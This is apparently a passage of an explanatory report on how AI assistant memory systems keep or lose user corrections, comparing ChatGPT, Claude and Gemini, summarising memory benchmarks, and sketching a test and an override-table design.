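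Some users can also switch back to the older list of saved memories and turn off "Reference chat history". OpenAI then schedules the information it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, though the chats themselves remain. A corrected note should last longer because the system no longer draws on old chats that contradict it. But this setup is similar to the 2024 version, which had the lowest scores in OpenAI's tests.

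### How Claude and Gemini store an edit

Anthropic and Google have made different choices about what their assistants store. The table compares ChatGPT with Gemini and the current and older versions of Claude.

| Assistant | What it stores | When the stored text changes | What happens to an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, since June 2026 | A memory summary, plus saved memories | Continually, in the background | It changes the summary, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it also stays as a separate instruction |
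| Claude, since August 2026 | Separate topics | While the user chats | It changes the topic for all later conversations |
| Claude, older version | One summary of past chats | Every 24 hours | It applies from the next conversation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it survives later rewrites |
| Gemini, since November 2026 | A memory summary, plus instructions the user has saved | The summary grows over days of use, while instructions stay until the user deletes them | It changes the summary, and Gemini keeps a history of changes |

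According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026. Claude now adds short files on separate topics during a conversation instead of summarizing the conversation after it ends. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user whose company has changed its name. Correcting one file should give every later conversation the new name. Users don't necessarily retype the file themselves. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that they describe the change they want in a prompt bar, so it makes sense to read the result before relying on it.

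Nothing in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* suggests that a scheduled process rebuilds these topics from old chats. If none does, a corrected fact can't return that way. But Claude could still save the old fact in a new topic if it came up in a later conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats for relevant passages, a feature that is on by default and has its own switch. A user who has corrected a topic may therefore still get an answer based on an old chat that contradicts the correction.

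Each project has its own memory, so someone who corrects a fact in Claude's general memory may have to correct it again in a project.

The change also means that deleting a chat no longer removes the memory entries made from it. Users have to delete those separately. In the older version, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, the daily summary drops whatever came from a deleted conversation. But edits should be safer in the new version, because the system doesn't rewrite the whole description each day.

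By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health and religious beliefs to memory. Anthropic's announcement gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude will remember if the user changes that setting. Suppose a user with the default setting mentions a gluten allergy, then later tells Claude that a doctor found the diagnosis was wrong. Neither statement should enter memory, but both remain in old chats. Claude would later know about the correction only if its search finds the chat that contains it.

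Gemini separates what users tell it to remember from what it infers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that saved instructions remain until the user deletes them, while Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of a saved instruction. A user who saved that instruction and later corrected only the memory summary might keep getting vegetarian recipes, because the instruction would still be saved.

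Gemini's new memory summary is a set of categories, such as relationships, work and interests, that users can edit directly (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Gemini also draws on connected apps, so the summary may contain facts that the user never mentioned in a chat.

In a test for *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, the reporter Ellis (2026) typed a request into the summary's text box to remove the fact that she had two cats. Afterwards Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it remembered that she had made a change concerning cats. This was one edit by one person, and she didn't report whether the fact came back later. A record of the change could help a correction last if it were used in later updates, but it would disappoint someone who wanted the subject removed altogether.

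Google says Gemini also deletes activity older than 18 months by default. Unless the man had changed that setting, the two-year-old chat in which he said he was vegetarian would be gone, but his recipe requests from the past year would still be there.

Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, has a simpler list. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* shows the assistant listing separate saved memories, such as "You like coffee", and offering to add, change or remove memories during the conversation.

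### Losing a correction within one chat

A correction can also weaken within the chat where the user made it. A language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Just after the man says he eats meat again, that sentence is near the end of the text, and the next menu will probably reflect it. Fifty messages later, it is one line among thousands of words. Models tend to use a remark less reliably when it is far back in a long text, especially when much of the surrounding text suggests the opposite. If the chat began with several tofu menus, those also remain in the text as examples of what ChatGPT has been giving him.

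Gemini users can turn off Personal Intelligence, the feature that draws on past chats and connected apps, partway through a chat. Google notes that Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat as context. If those parts include a menu based on the old diet, the menu could keep influencing Gemini's answers after the feature is off.

Corrections can also get lost when a chat grows very long. Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with something shorter, such as 600 words in place of 30,000. "The user planned weekly dinners, mostly with tofu and beans" might be a fair summary of those messages, but it omits the one sentence in which he asked for meat. The model then no longer has the correction, even though the user can still scroll up and read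 it.

The cutoff can also depend on time. According to Google, Gemini uses only the last 24 hours of a conversation as context in temporary chats and in chats with the "Keep activity" setting off. Someone who corrected Gemini in a temporary chat on Monday morning and returned to it on Tuesday afternoon would have to make the correction again.

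## How well do assistants keep to a corrected preference in tests?

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, because OpenAI's evaluations of ChatGPT's memory don't include corrections. Each benchmark is a set of scripted conversations followed by questions with known answers. LongMemEval made it standard to ask about facts that change during the conversations. Benchmarks from 2026 make the change harder to notice, and some record which memories a system retrieved before it answered. But most of them test a change in the user's life, and only a few have the user ask for a correction.

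### When a later remark makes a memory wrong

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which something the user says later makes an earlier memory wrong without contradicting it outright. Both remarks sit in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long. The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in total.

In one scenario, a user says they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that the doctor wants their leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. The three questions test different abilities:

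- **Does the model know the current state?** The researchers ask whether the user still commutes by bike. A model passes if it recognizes that this is probably no longer true.
- **Does it resist a question that assumes the old state?** They ask for a new scenic cycling route, since the user enjoys the ride so much. A model passes if it points out the problem and fails if it suggests a route.
- **Does it act on the new state?** The user has to be at the office tomorrow for a meeting and asks how best to get there. The question mentions neither the bike nor the leg. Suggesting a taxi passes, while suggesting the bike or giving only vague advice fails.

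In half of the scenarios, including this one, a change in one fact (the leg) affects another (the commute). In the other half, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

The table shows how often some of the systems passed. LightMem is a memory system, software that stores notes about the user and retrieves some of them for the language model.

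| System | Knows the current state | Resists the old assumption | Acts on the new state | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

All nine language models did worst when the question assumed that the user's old situation still held. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered correctly when asked directly about a change, such as whether the user still cycled, but it went along with the false assumption almost four times out of five. Scenarios in which one fact affected another were also harder. Gemini passed 69% of them on the direct question, compared with 92% of scenarios about a single fact.

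A newer model scored higher on the same 400 scenarios. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 69.8% of the questions when the conversation history was in its input, and between 36% and 57% when it relied on one of four memory systems. It passed 10.6% with no history at all, so a few of the questions don't need memory. The researchers used their own prompts and a different model as judge, so the gap between 55.2% and 69.8% doesn't measure progress.

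These scores are weak evidence of whether an assistant obeys a plain correction, because Chao and colleagues excluded any scenario in which the user says something like "I no longer" or "actually, I now". The man's statement that he eats meat again is a much clearer signal than a remark about a leg cast. But a later request can still contain the old assumption, for example if he asks the assistant to continue last month's meal plan. Every model did worst on requests of this kind.

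### When the newest statement should not win

A system could pass many tests of changed facts by always trusting the latest statement. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, check for this by including cases where that rule fails. They distinguish three types of conflict:

- In a **dynamic conflict**, a later statement replaces an earlier one because the user's life has changed. Someone moves to another city or changes jobs.
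- In a **static conflict**, a later statement is false and should not replace the earlier one. A user's birthplace comes up correctly in one conversation and wrongly in another.
- In a **conditional conflict**, both statements are true under different conditions. A user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

The researchers simulated 12 users, each with about 52 conversations and 124 questions. They tested six memory systems, all of which used a small GPT-5 model wherever they needed a language model. The table shows the share of correct answers.

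| Memory system | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |

LangMem was best at replacing outdated facts and worst at keeping two preferences that apply at different times. A system that readily overwrites old notes would produce this pattern. Such a system could also apply a narrow correction too broadly, for example by no longer suggesting coffee at all after a user said "no coffee in the evening".

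Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference where it doesn't belong. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the preference should be used in only one. For instance, an assistant shouldn't plan a vegetarian birthday dinner for a steak-loving friend just because the user is vegetarian. All eight models tested tended to apply the preference even where it didn't belong.

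In a static conflict, a user might give their birthplace as Leeds in March and York in October. The October statement could be a mistake or a correction, but the benchmark defines the earlier value as true. A system that scored well by keeping whatever it heard first would therefore also reject genuine corrections. To tell mistakes from corrections, it would have to know whether the user meant to correct the earlier statement.

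### Can the system write the update down?

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) test the writing step separately in *AlpsBench*. They took 2,500 long dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and drew up a list of memories for each user. The model gets this list and a new dialogue, and has to update the list by keeping, adding or modifying entries.

The F1 score combines the share of the model's entries that are right with the share of the right entries that it includes, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 0.779, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.769, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both at 0.754. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling that even the strongest models hit. The task itself may partly explain the ceiling, since two human annotators' lists scored only 0.844 when compared with each other. The score also covers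 additions and entries that should stay unchanged, so it doesn't show how often a model handled a correction properly.

The histories are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues containing the updates, and people checked them. This may have given GPT-5.2 a slight advantage. It also leaves unclear how well models handle the way real people say they have changed their minds.

### When the user asks for a change

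Goel and colleagues also test deliberate requests. In each of 100 scenarios, the user mentions a chain of related facts over several conversations, then changes one fact and asks the assistant to forget another. The researchers ask the same questions before and after these requests, and count a request as successful only if the assistant gave the old answer beforehand.

The best memory system, the team's prototype MilaMem, forgot 47% of the facts it was supposed to forget. Letta forgot 19%, and the other systems forgot none. The systems did far worse on edits, with at most 6 out of 164 succeeding. GPT-5.6 Luna made only one successful edit, even with the history in its input.

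The edit questions test facts that depend on the changed one, so the results don't mean that assistants ignore 96% of corrections. If a user's office moved, for example, the assistant would also have to update the commute. It also had to give only the new answer, so "you used to take the train, but now you drive" would fail, although most users would be happy with it. The software connecting Mem0 to the test offered no way to delete anything, which explains some of the deletion scores. The results do show that when one fact changes, assistants rarely give only the new answer about the facts that depend on it.

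*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making a correction. It studies what happens when AI agents that keep notes about their users save a questionable claim. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent builds it around keeping everything.

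In tests of the model MiniMax-M3, the user either took the claim back in conversation or asked the agent to correct or delete the saved note. The figures show how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| Agent software | No correction | Retracted in conversation | Asked to edit the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-Agent | 36.3% | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| OpenClaw | 37.9% | 35.1% | 31.6% |

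When the agent had never saved the claim, the rate was 30.0% for Hermes-Agent and 32.6% for OpenClaw, because the model sometimes takes the same position on its own. Asking the agent to edit its notes brought the rate down to about that level, while retracting the claim closed only about half of the gap. This supports correcting the stored note instead of just mentioning the change in a chat. But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing requests. The agent's answers improved anyway, but the follow-up chat came too soon to show whether the remaining text would regain its influence.

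Such scores go out of date quickly. In the same study's tests with Hermes-Agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on the claim 70.8% of the time overall, and its newer GPT-6 Sol did so 15.2% of the time. Across the newest models from four companies, agents still relied on the claim more often when they had saved it (40.8%) than when they hadn't (16.8%).

### Storing, retrieving or using the correction

An assistant that goes back to an old preference may have failed to store the correction, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and not used it. The most common failure differs between benchmarks.

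Tao and colleagues mostly blame retrieval. For each question, they checked whether the memory containing the right answer was among the top three the system retrieved. On questions with dynamic conflicts, MemOS retrieved that memory 55% of the time and answered 38% of all the questions correctly. If every correct answer relied on that memory, MemOS got 45 of every 100 questions wrong because it hadn't retrieved the memory, and about 17 wrong even though it had. LangMem was an exception. It retrieved the right memory for 78% of these questions but answered only 50% of them correctly, so it failed more often at using the memory than at retrieving it.

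Chao and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about LightMem. LightMem retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of questions that were either directly about the old state or based on the false assumption that it still held. Even when it retrieved the remark, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the others. In one case, it correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but still supplied neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them.

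Part of this disagreement comes from how the papers define retrieval. STALE counts a memory as retrieved if it appears among the top 20 results, while MemConflict requires it to be in the top three. On STALE's direct questions, the old memory came first 88% of the time and the new one 5%. In the Seattle case, the highest-ranked memory about Austin was tenth, which would have been a retrieval failure under MemConflict's rule. The changes in MemConflict are also explicit, so a model that receives the right memory has less to infer.

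Both results stem from a storage problem. When a new remark arrived, LightMem compared it with the three most similar stored memories. The outdated memory was among them 60.5% of the time, but the system marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories for updating. It stored the new fact and kept the old one as equally valid. Both were then candidates in every later search, and the old one often ranked higher because its wording was closer to the question.

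Some apparent retrieval failures may also be storage failures. Memobase did no better on conditional conflicts when it retrieved five memories instead of two, which suggests that it had never stored the condition in a usable form. The search method also affects retrieval. In AlpsBench, the task was to find one relevant memory among 1,000 irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, which could read all the candidates, found it more than 94% of the time. A small embedding model found it 49% of the time, and a standard keyword search found it 21% of the time.

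GPT-5.6 Luna answered the same questions with and without a memory system, which allows a rough estimate of how many failures come from storage and retrieval. With the whole history in its input, storage and retrieval could hardly fail, yet it still missed 30% of the questions. With HippoRAG, the best memory system on this test, it missed 43.5%, so more than two thirds of those failures might have happened anyway. With Letta, it missed 64%, and storage and retrieval would account for about half of those failures. Including the whole history takes 238,000 tokens per question, compared with under 7,000 for the memory systems. It also works poorly with longer histories, scoring about 30% on another benchmark with histories of up to a million tokens, well below all four memory systems.

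Models can fail to use a preference even when nothing contradicts it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether 16 systems could recall a preference and then apply it to a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of the preferences that users had stated outright but acted on only 72% of them. Across all systems, health and therapy preferences were among the least likely to affect the answer. PrefEval (2025) tests whether a model keeps following a stated preference as the chat gets longer, but it predates most of the models discussed here.

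*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap when two memories really conflict. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing the conflict than at responding sensibly to it, for example by asking the user which memory to follow.

Results for the final step were better in *StaleBench* (2026), a newer test, where the model mostly answered correctly once the search had found the current value. LangMem put that value first in 77% of searches, and the model answered 83% of questions correctly from the top five results. That share rose to 92% when the researchers clarified what each question referred to and merged memories about the same subject.

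The results suggest that how assistants fail depends on how clearly the user announced the change. If the change was only implied, models often fail to infer its consequences, even when given the evidence. If the user stated it plainly, the more common problem is that the old memory stays in the store and outranks the new one. Most deliberate corrections are stated plainly, so removing or demoting the old memory should help them more than better search alone.

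### What these tests leave out

Software plays the user in nearly all of these tests. Simulated users state their preferences more clearly than real people do, and they don't forget what they said or partly change their minds. The tests mostly use research systems, or commercial models connected to them. None of the tests has someone edit the memory summary in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and then check what the assistant does.

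Few tests distinguish a deliberate correction from a passing remark. "I had a great steak last night" and "Stop treating me as a vegetarian" both suggest that the user eats meat, but only the second should settle the question. No benchmark described here places each sentence in an otherwise identical user history and checks whether the assistant treats the second as more binding.

The most serious gap in these tests is that they usually build the memory only once before the questions are asked, whereas a real assistant may rewrite its summary hundreds of times. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks stored memories through repeated rewrites. With more rewrites, more of the memories misstate when an event happened or whether it was only planned. In one example, a woman's plan to start an academy becomes a statement that she is already building it. In the same way, "is thinking of eating meat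 again" could turn into "eats meat", or "used to be vegetarian" into "vegetarian".

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that rewriting entries in place does more damage than any other part of the updating process. It studies notes an agent keeps about how to do tasks, so it shows a risk for user preferences but doesn't measure that risk.

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) checks again some time after a correction. In one case, the system was asked what a woman had done to help children, recorded the wrong events, and was then corrected. In the next search, the correction came first and the system answered correctly, but the other four of the top five results were traces of the old answer, including a note that it no longer applied. A measure of the old answer's presence in memory did not change between the earlier check and the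 later one.

### A test of whether a correction lasts

A better test would follow one correction through many rebuilds. It could work like this:

1. Give several hundred simulated users an old preference, such as a vegetarian diet, spread over a dozen chats. Check that the assistant uses it.
2. Divide the users at random. Some edit the stored memory, some state the correction in a chat, some only mention eating a steak, and some do nothing. A further group has never been vegetarian.
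3. Add chats about unrelated subjects, such as spreadsheets and train tickets. None of them mentions food, so a returning preference can't reflect a change of mind.
4. Rebuild the memory repeatedly, and question the assistant after 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 rebuilds.
5. Use new wording each time. Ask directly about the diet, make a request that assumes the old one, and ask for a week of dinners. Count "plant-based" and "avoids meat" as the old preference too.

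The uncorrected users and those who were never vegetarian provide the baselines for measuring reversion. If the assistant plans meatless weeks for 90% of uncorrected users and 5% of those who were never vegetarian, a rise from 8% to 75% among users who edited their memory would mean that most of the corrections had reverted.

Small losses add up over repeated rebuilds. If each rebuild had a 3% chance of permanently dropping a correction, 97% of corrections would survive the first rebuild, and a test that stopped there would make the system look reliable. After 30 rebuilds, only about 40% (0.97³⁰) would remain.

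The researchers should question a copy of the assistant each time, since a question about diet might be saved to memory and refresh the correction. They should also save the stored memories and search results along with each reply. If the correction is missing from the store, a rebuild lost it. If it is in the store but not in the search results, retrieval failed. If it is in the results but the menu still follows the old preference, the model didn't use it.

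Outsiders can't copy a ChatGPT account or trigger a rebuild, so they would need a separate account for each interval and would have to wait days or weeks between checks. They could still record the visible summary at each check. If "vegetarian" reappeared there, they would know the correction had been undone, even if the assistant hadn't yet suggested a meatless dinner.

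## What memory designs keep a correction in force?

Old memories often outrank new ones, so whether a correction lasts depends largely on what the system does with the old entry. A survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, quoted in Bronsdon's *The State of Agent Memory* (2026), found less work on "governing, recovering, or relinquishing" stored information than on accumulating and retrieving it. A few designs from 2026 do address how to handle old entries.

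### One budget under four rules

Suppose a designer tells her assistant that a client's budget is $30,000, and later that the client has raised it to $50,000. A week later, she says the $50,000 was a mistake, which makes the budget $30,000 again, but she doesn't repeat that figure. Qin and Lu (2026) use this sequence in *Memory of Memory* to argue that a system has to record which value replaced which.

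The table shows how four rules handle the sequence. The last column gives results from a similar test, in which a system learned where an object was, received a mistaken update, and was then told the update was wrong.

| What happens to the old entry | After the raise | After the withdrawal | First value recovered, at once / after 32 other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | $30,000 and $50,000 both count as current | The model has to work out the answer from all three remarks each time | 97.9% / 92.0% |
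| Let the newest win | $50,000 is current, and $30,000 remains as an expired entry | Nothing makes the expired entry current again | 0% / 0% |
| Delete the old one | Only $50,000 remains | There is no earlier figure to go back to | 0% / 0% |
| Mark it as replaced and keep the link | $50,000 is current and linked to $30,000 | The system follows the link back to $30,000 | 100% / 100% |

Qin and Lu ran 140 cases with a small language model and counted only those in which the system had accepted the mistaken update. To test "let the newest win", they used Graphiti, a memory system that dates its facts. Graphiti still stored the first location in every case but had no operation for reopening an expired fact. Its second figure covers only 16 cases. To test deletion, they switched off the part of their own system that keeps old values.

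Keeping both looks nearly as good as keeping the link, but only because the model had just one change to work out. In another test, each object moved several times while four other objects also moved. A model that had to work out the latest location from retrieved updates was right every time after one move, 72.9% of the time after two and 25% after eight. The updates it needed were nearly always among those retrieved, but it mixed up their order. A system that recorded each move as it happened stayed at 100%.

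The designer can make her correction less dependent on the memory design by restating the right figure. If she says "The $50,000 was a mistake, it's still $30,000", even a system that deletes old values has the right figure to store.

### Operations for changing a memory

Qin and Lu's prototype files each fact under a key, such as "client budget", and links it to the statements that support it. When a new statement arrives, a language model chooses what to do with it:

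- **Accept** makes the new value current and marks the old one as superseded.
- **Contest** keeps the old value for now, flags it as disputed and stores the new one as an alternative.
- **Reject** marks the current value as wrong, which is different from out of date. A replacement takes over if the user gave one. Otherwise the previous value returns.
- **Revoke** withdraws the current value, leaves a marker called a tombstone, and restores the previous value if there is one.
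- **Resolve** settles a dispute by making one alternative current and marking the others as wrong.

A sixth operation only adds support for an existing value. In the budget example, the system accepts $30,000, accepts $50,000 and then revokes it. If two colleagues had given different budgets on the same day, it should contest the second figure until someone settles the matter.

The researchers tested disputes with 140 pairs of conflicting reports, each followed by a check that settled the conflict. The prototype flagged every dispute before the check and answered correctly 97.9% of the time after it. With a store that kept all the reports, the model also noticed most of the disputes, but it answered correctly only 57.1% of the time after the check.

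Ordinary conversation is harder because people mention changes in passing. On 78 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, the prototype did worse when it answered only from its table of current values than when it searched the old messages. With the table, it answered 52.6% correctly and gave an outdated answer to 33.3% of the questions where one was possible. In one conversation, an aside about looking forward to owning a home changed a figure from $350,000 to $400,000, and the small model recorded neither number. A larger model recorded both. Across all the questions, using the larger model raised accuracy to 61.5% and cut the rate of outdated answers to 20.4%.

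When the system searched the messages and dropped the older of any two that gave different values for the same thing, outdated answers fell further, from 23.6% to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 69.2% to 65.4%. Dropping the older message does harm when a question needs both, such as how many films the user has watched. When the system dropped older messages for all 500 questions in the benchmark, overall accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%.

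For user corrections, the most serious gap is that the prototype doesn't weigh where a statement came from, so an untrusted observation can replace a trusted value, as Qin and Lu acknowledge. If the lapsed vegetarian told it that he eats meat and later asked for three tofu recipes, it might accept "vegetarian" as the newer value. It would still have a link to his correction, but the correction would no longer be in force. Nearly all the operations in their tests on realistic data were plain accepts, so the evidence for the other operations comes from small, controlled tests.

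### When an old preference is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, keep a running count of the evidence for each stored preference. If s observations support it and f contradict it, the system estimates the chance that it still holds as:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes a preference if this estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support the preference, provided there are at least three. Revoked preferences leave the searchable memory but stay in an archive, and new evidence can bring them back.

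A stricter version, TEPA-Full, tests a candidate preference before promoting it. By default it runs three checks: whether the candidate improves the result on a task where it should help, whether it avoids harm on a task where it shouldn't apply, and whether it leaves unrelated subjects alone. At least 60% of the checks must pass, including one where the candidate should help.

The researchers tested this on 50 simulated streams of 160 tasks each, in which a user's new feedback sometimes contradicted a long-standing profile. Each stream had four phases of 40 tasks, and in one phase the user's preferences fully reversed.

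| Memory | Success over all phases | Success during full reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only (keeps everything active) | 67.6%* | 13.8% |
| Newest wins | 68.6% | not reported |
| Newest wins, with TEPA-Full's checks | 86.3% | about 63%* |
| No memory | about 91%* | 83.7% |
| TEPA-Full | 91.0% | 87.2% |

*Calculated from the differences in the paper.

During full reversal, a system that kept everything did far worse than one with no memory. The paper also compares the 68.6% for "newest wins" with the 83.7% for no memory, but the first figure covers all phases and the second covers only the reversal. Across all phases, the figure for no memory is about 91%.

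In this test, TEPA-Full prevented harm but did no better overall than having no memory. That may be because the newest feedback determined the right answer, which left little for a long-term profile to add.

TEPA suits changes that a system has to infer, but by itself it would handle an explicit correction poorly because it would count the correction as one more observation. If 20 recipe requests supported "vegetarian", the estimate would be 21/22, or 0.95, and a single contradiction would lower it only to 0.91. The rule about recent outcomes reacts faster but still needs more than one contradiction. In a simpler test where the right tool for a task changed without warning, TEPA succeeded 95% of the time during the reversal, failing about two of 40 tasks. Two wrong menus would be tolerable when the assistant has to infer a change, but not after the user has stated it.

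When new facts are stated outright, the simpler "newest wins" rule can be enough. On a set of questions about such facts from another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, that rule and TEPA both scored 89%, while append-only memory scored 58.3%.

### How far should one complaint reach?

Sometimes an assistant learns that a memory is wrong before it learns what is right. Suppose a user complains that a restaurant suggestion was for the wrong city. The complaint doesn't reveal the new city, or whether the stored commute and gym are also out of date. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether the assistant should stop using the stored city but keep using the rest as before, or become more cautious about everything it has stored.

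RegimeCouncil starts by estimating whether memory helped. For each answer that gets feedback, it takes the score of an answer written with the memory and subtracts the score of one written without it. A negative result means the memory did harm. A "local" rule depends only on the latest result for the fact in question. A "global" rule adds up the last 32 results across all facts and uses memory only if the total is positive. The system follows the local rule unless the global one would have done better over the last eight results.

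If the user has moved house, several stored facts become wrong at once, and the global rule stops the assistant from using the others before the user has to complain about each one. If only the user's gym has changed, the local rule lets the assistant keep using the other facts.

Kang and colleagues compared this with always using one rule or the other, and RegimeCouncil beat the better rule in all 30 test settings. The median gain was 7.3 percentage points on requests where the rules disagreed. Over all requests, the gain was smaller, at 2.0 to 2.3 points in the main tests and 3.0 to 5.4 points on real facts that had changed over the years. Late feedback reduced RegimeCouncil's advantage. With 16 stored facts, the standard version lost its advantage once feedback arrived eight requests late, but a variant that used the global rule for facts without clear feedback kept it.

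The RegimeCouncil tests deliberately delayed updates to the memory store. When updates were prompt, simply using memory was enough. An explicit correction usually lets the system update the corrected fact promptly, so RegimeCouncil matters more for related facts, such as a stored commute that is out of date after an office move.

### A procedure assembled from these parts

None of these designs gives a user's correction lasting priority over inferences, but several of their parts could be combined with a separate table of overrides. The procedure below is one way to combine these published parts, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

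```
log:        every chat, click and edit, with an ID and a date
inferred:   topic, scope, value, source IDs, status
overrides:  topic, scope, value, USE or BLOCK, the user's own words,
            the override it replaced, status

correct(new):
    old = the active override that new replaces, if any
    mark old as replaced
    save new as active, with a link to old

withdraw(override):
    mark it as revoked
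    make the override it replaced active again, if any
    release the inferred entries it was holding back

lookup(request, setting):
    rules = active overrides that fit the request and setting
    facts = inferred entries and old chat passages that fit the request
    drop every fact that a rule contradicts or blocks
    return rules first, then facts

rebuild():
    drafts = new entries inferred from the log, with source IDs
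    for each draft:
        if an active override contradicts or blocks it, hold it back
        otherwise, mark it as current
    replace the inferred table with the drafts
```

When the man says he eats meat again, the system saves this as an override with the instruction USE. The next rebuild still finds forty tofu recipes and may draft "vegetarian", but it withholds the draft. When he asks for a week of dinners, the lookup puts his correction first and drops the old message calling himself a vegetarian. The lookup can keep a tofu recipe, since liking tofu doesn't contradict eating meat.

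The rebuild never changes the overrides, much as Instagram's profile updates leave users' edits unchanged. Each override links to the one it replaced, a design taken from *Memory of Memory*. Because of this link, withdrawing the $50,000 override in the budget sequence makes the $30,000 one active again.

Anthropic's developer platform has a tool that could support part of the rebuild. A "dream" reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, accepts instructions, and writes its results to a separate store. A developer could include the overrides in the instructions, then check the new store against them before switching over, because a model can overlook an instruction.

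The procedure fits assistants better than recommenders. If a recommender's profile of a user is an embedding, it has no separate entries to hold back, so the overrides have to apply to the candidate videos or products instead.

### Why a deletion needs a marker

If a user deletes an inference without replacing it, nothing in the ordinary store prevents the system from making it again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who deletes the message "I live in Paris" while later messages still reveal the city. A system that reads those messages can again infer that the user lives in Paris.

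In the procedure above, the deletion creates an override with the instruction BLOCK. It works like the tombstone in Qin and Lu's prototype but has an extra job. Their tombstone records that a value was withdrawn, while this one also tells each rebuild not to restore it. The block applies to inferences. If the user later says that she lives in Paris, her statement replaces it. (Whether enough new behaviour should also lift a block is a matter for the next section.)

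A system could instead delete everything that might depend on the forgotten message, but this can remove many harmless memories too. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested mem0, a widely used memory system that gives its language model the last ten messages whenever it writes a new memory, so any memory written soon after a forgotten message might contain something from it. In a run with 11 memories, deleting every such memory would have left only one. The system would then have to infer the harmless memories again from the remaining messages, and without a marker it could infer the unwanted one too.

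### Matching other wordings without blocking too much

A block on the inferred preference "vegetarian" should also block "plant-based" and "avoids meat", but not "likes tofu" or "has a vegetarian partner". Exact matching would miss the first two, while a broad comparison of meanings might block all four.

Even a fairly accurate matcher can block more good entries than bad ones. Suppose a rebuild drafts 300 entries, four of which restate the withdrawn preference. A matcher that catches 90% of the restatements and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else would stop 3.6 of the four on average, along with about six unrelated entries. Wrongly blocked entries are hard for users to notice, because the only sign is that the assistant fails to remember something. Holding blocked drafts instead of discarding them at least lets someone find and release the good ones.

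Qin and Lu's prototype decides in two steps whether two entries are about the same thing. It first compares embeddings of the entries' keys, such as "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km". If the embeddings are similar enough, it asks a language model whether the keys name the same attribute. The prompt contains only the keys, not the values. When the researchers included the values, the model accepted 2 of 135 proposed matches, compared with 37 of 133 without them.

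In a test with 239 real attributes, the system created 346 entries, so some attributes had more than one. The two-step check reduced the entries to 307 and cut the rate of outdated answers from 9.4% to 4.7%. But in a much longer test, 13% of the attributes that had changed still had an outdated duplicate.

Looser matching can reduce outdated answers, but it also merges entries that don't belong together. When Qin and Lu lowered the similarity needed to merge two entries from 0.85 to 0.70, outdated answers on the LongMemEval questions fell from 20.4% to 13%, but the wrong merges reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 57.7%. TEPA also depends on correct matching. Its success rate in the reversal test fell from 95% to 77.7% when the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys. They had supplied the correct keys themselves, whereas a real assistant has to infer them from conversation.

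The threshold should depend on how much harm an error would do. If the match misses "plant-based", the assistant suggests another tofu dinner. But if the user has asked it never to mention a miscarriage, missing a paraphrase is much worse than forgetting a few harmless facts, so the match should be broader.

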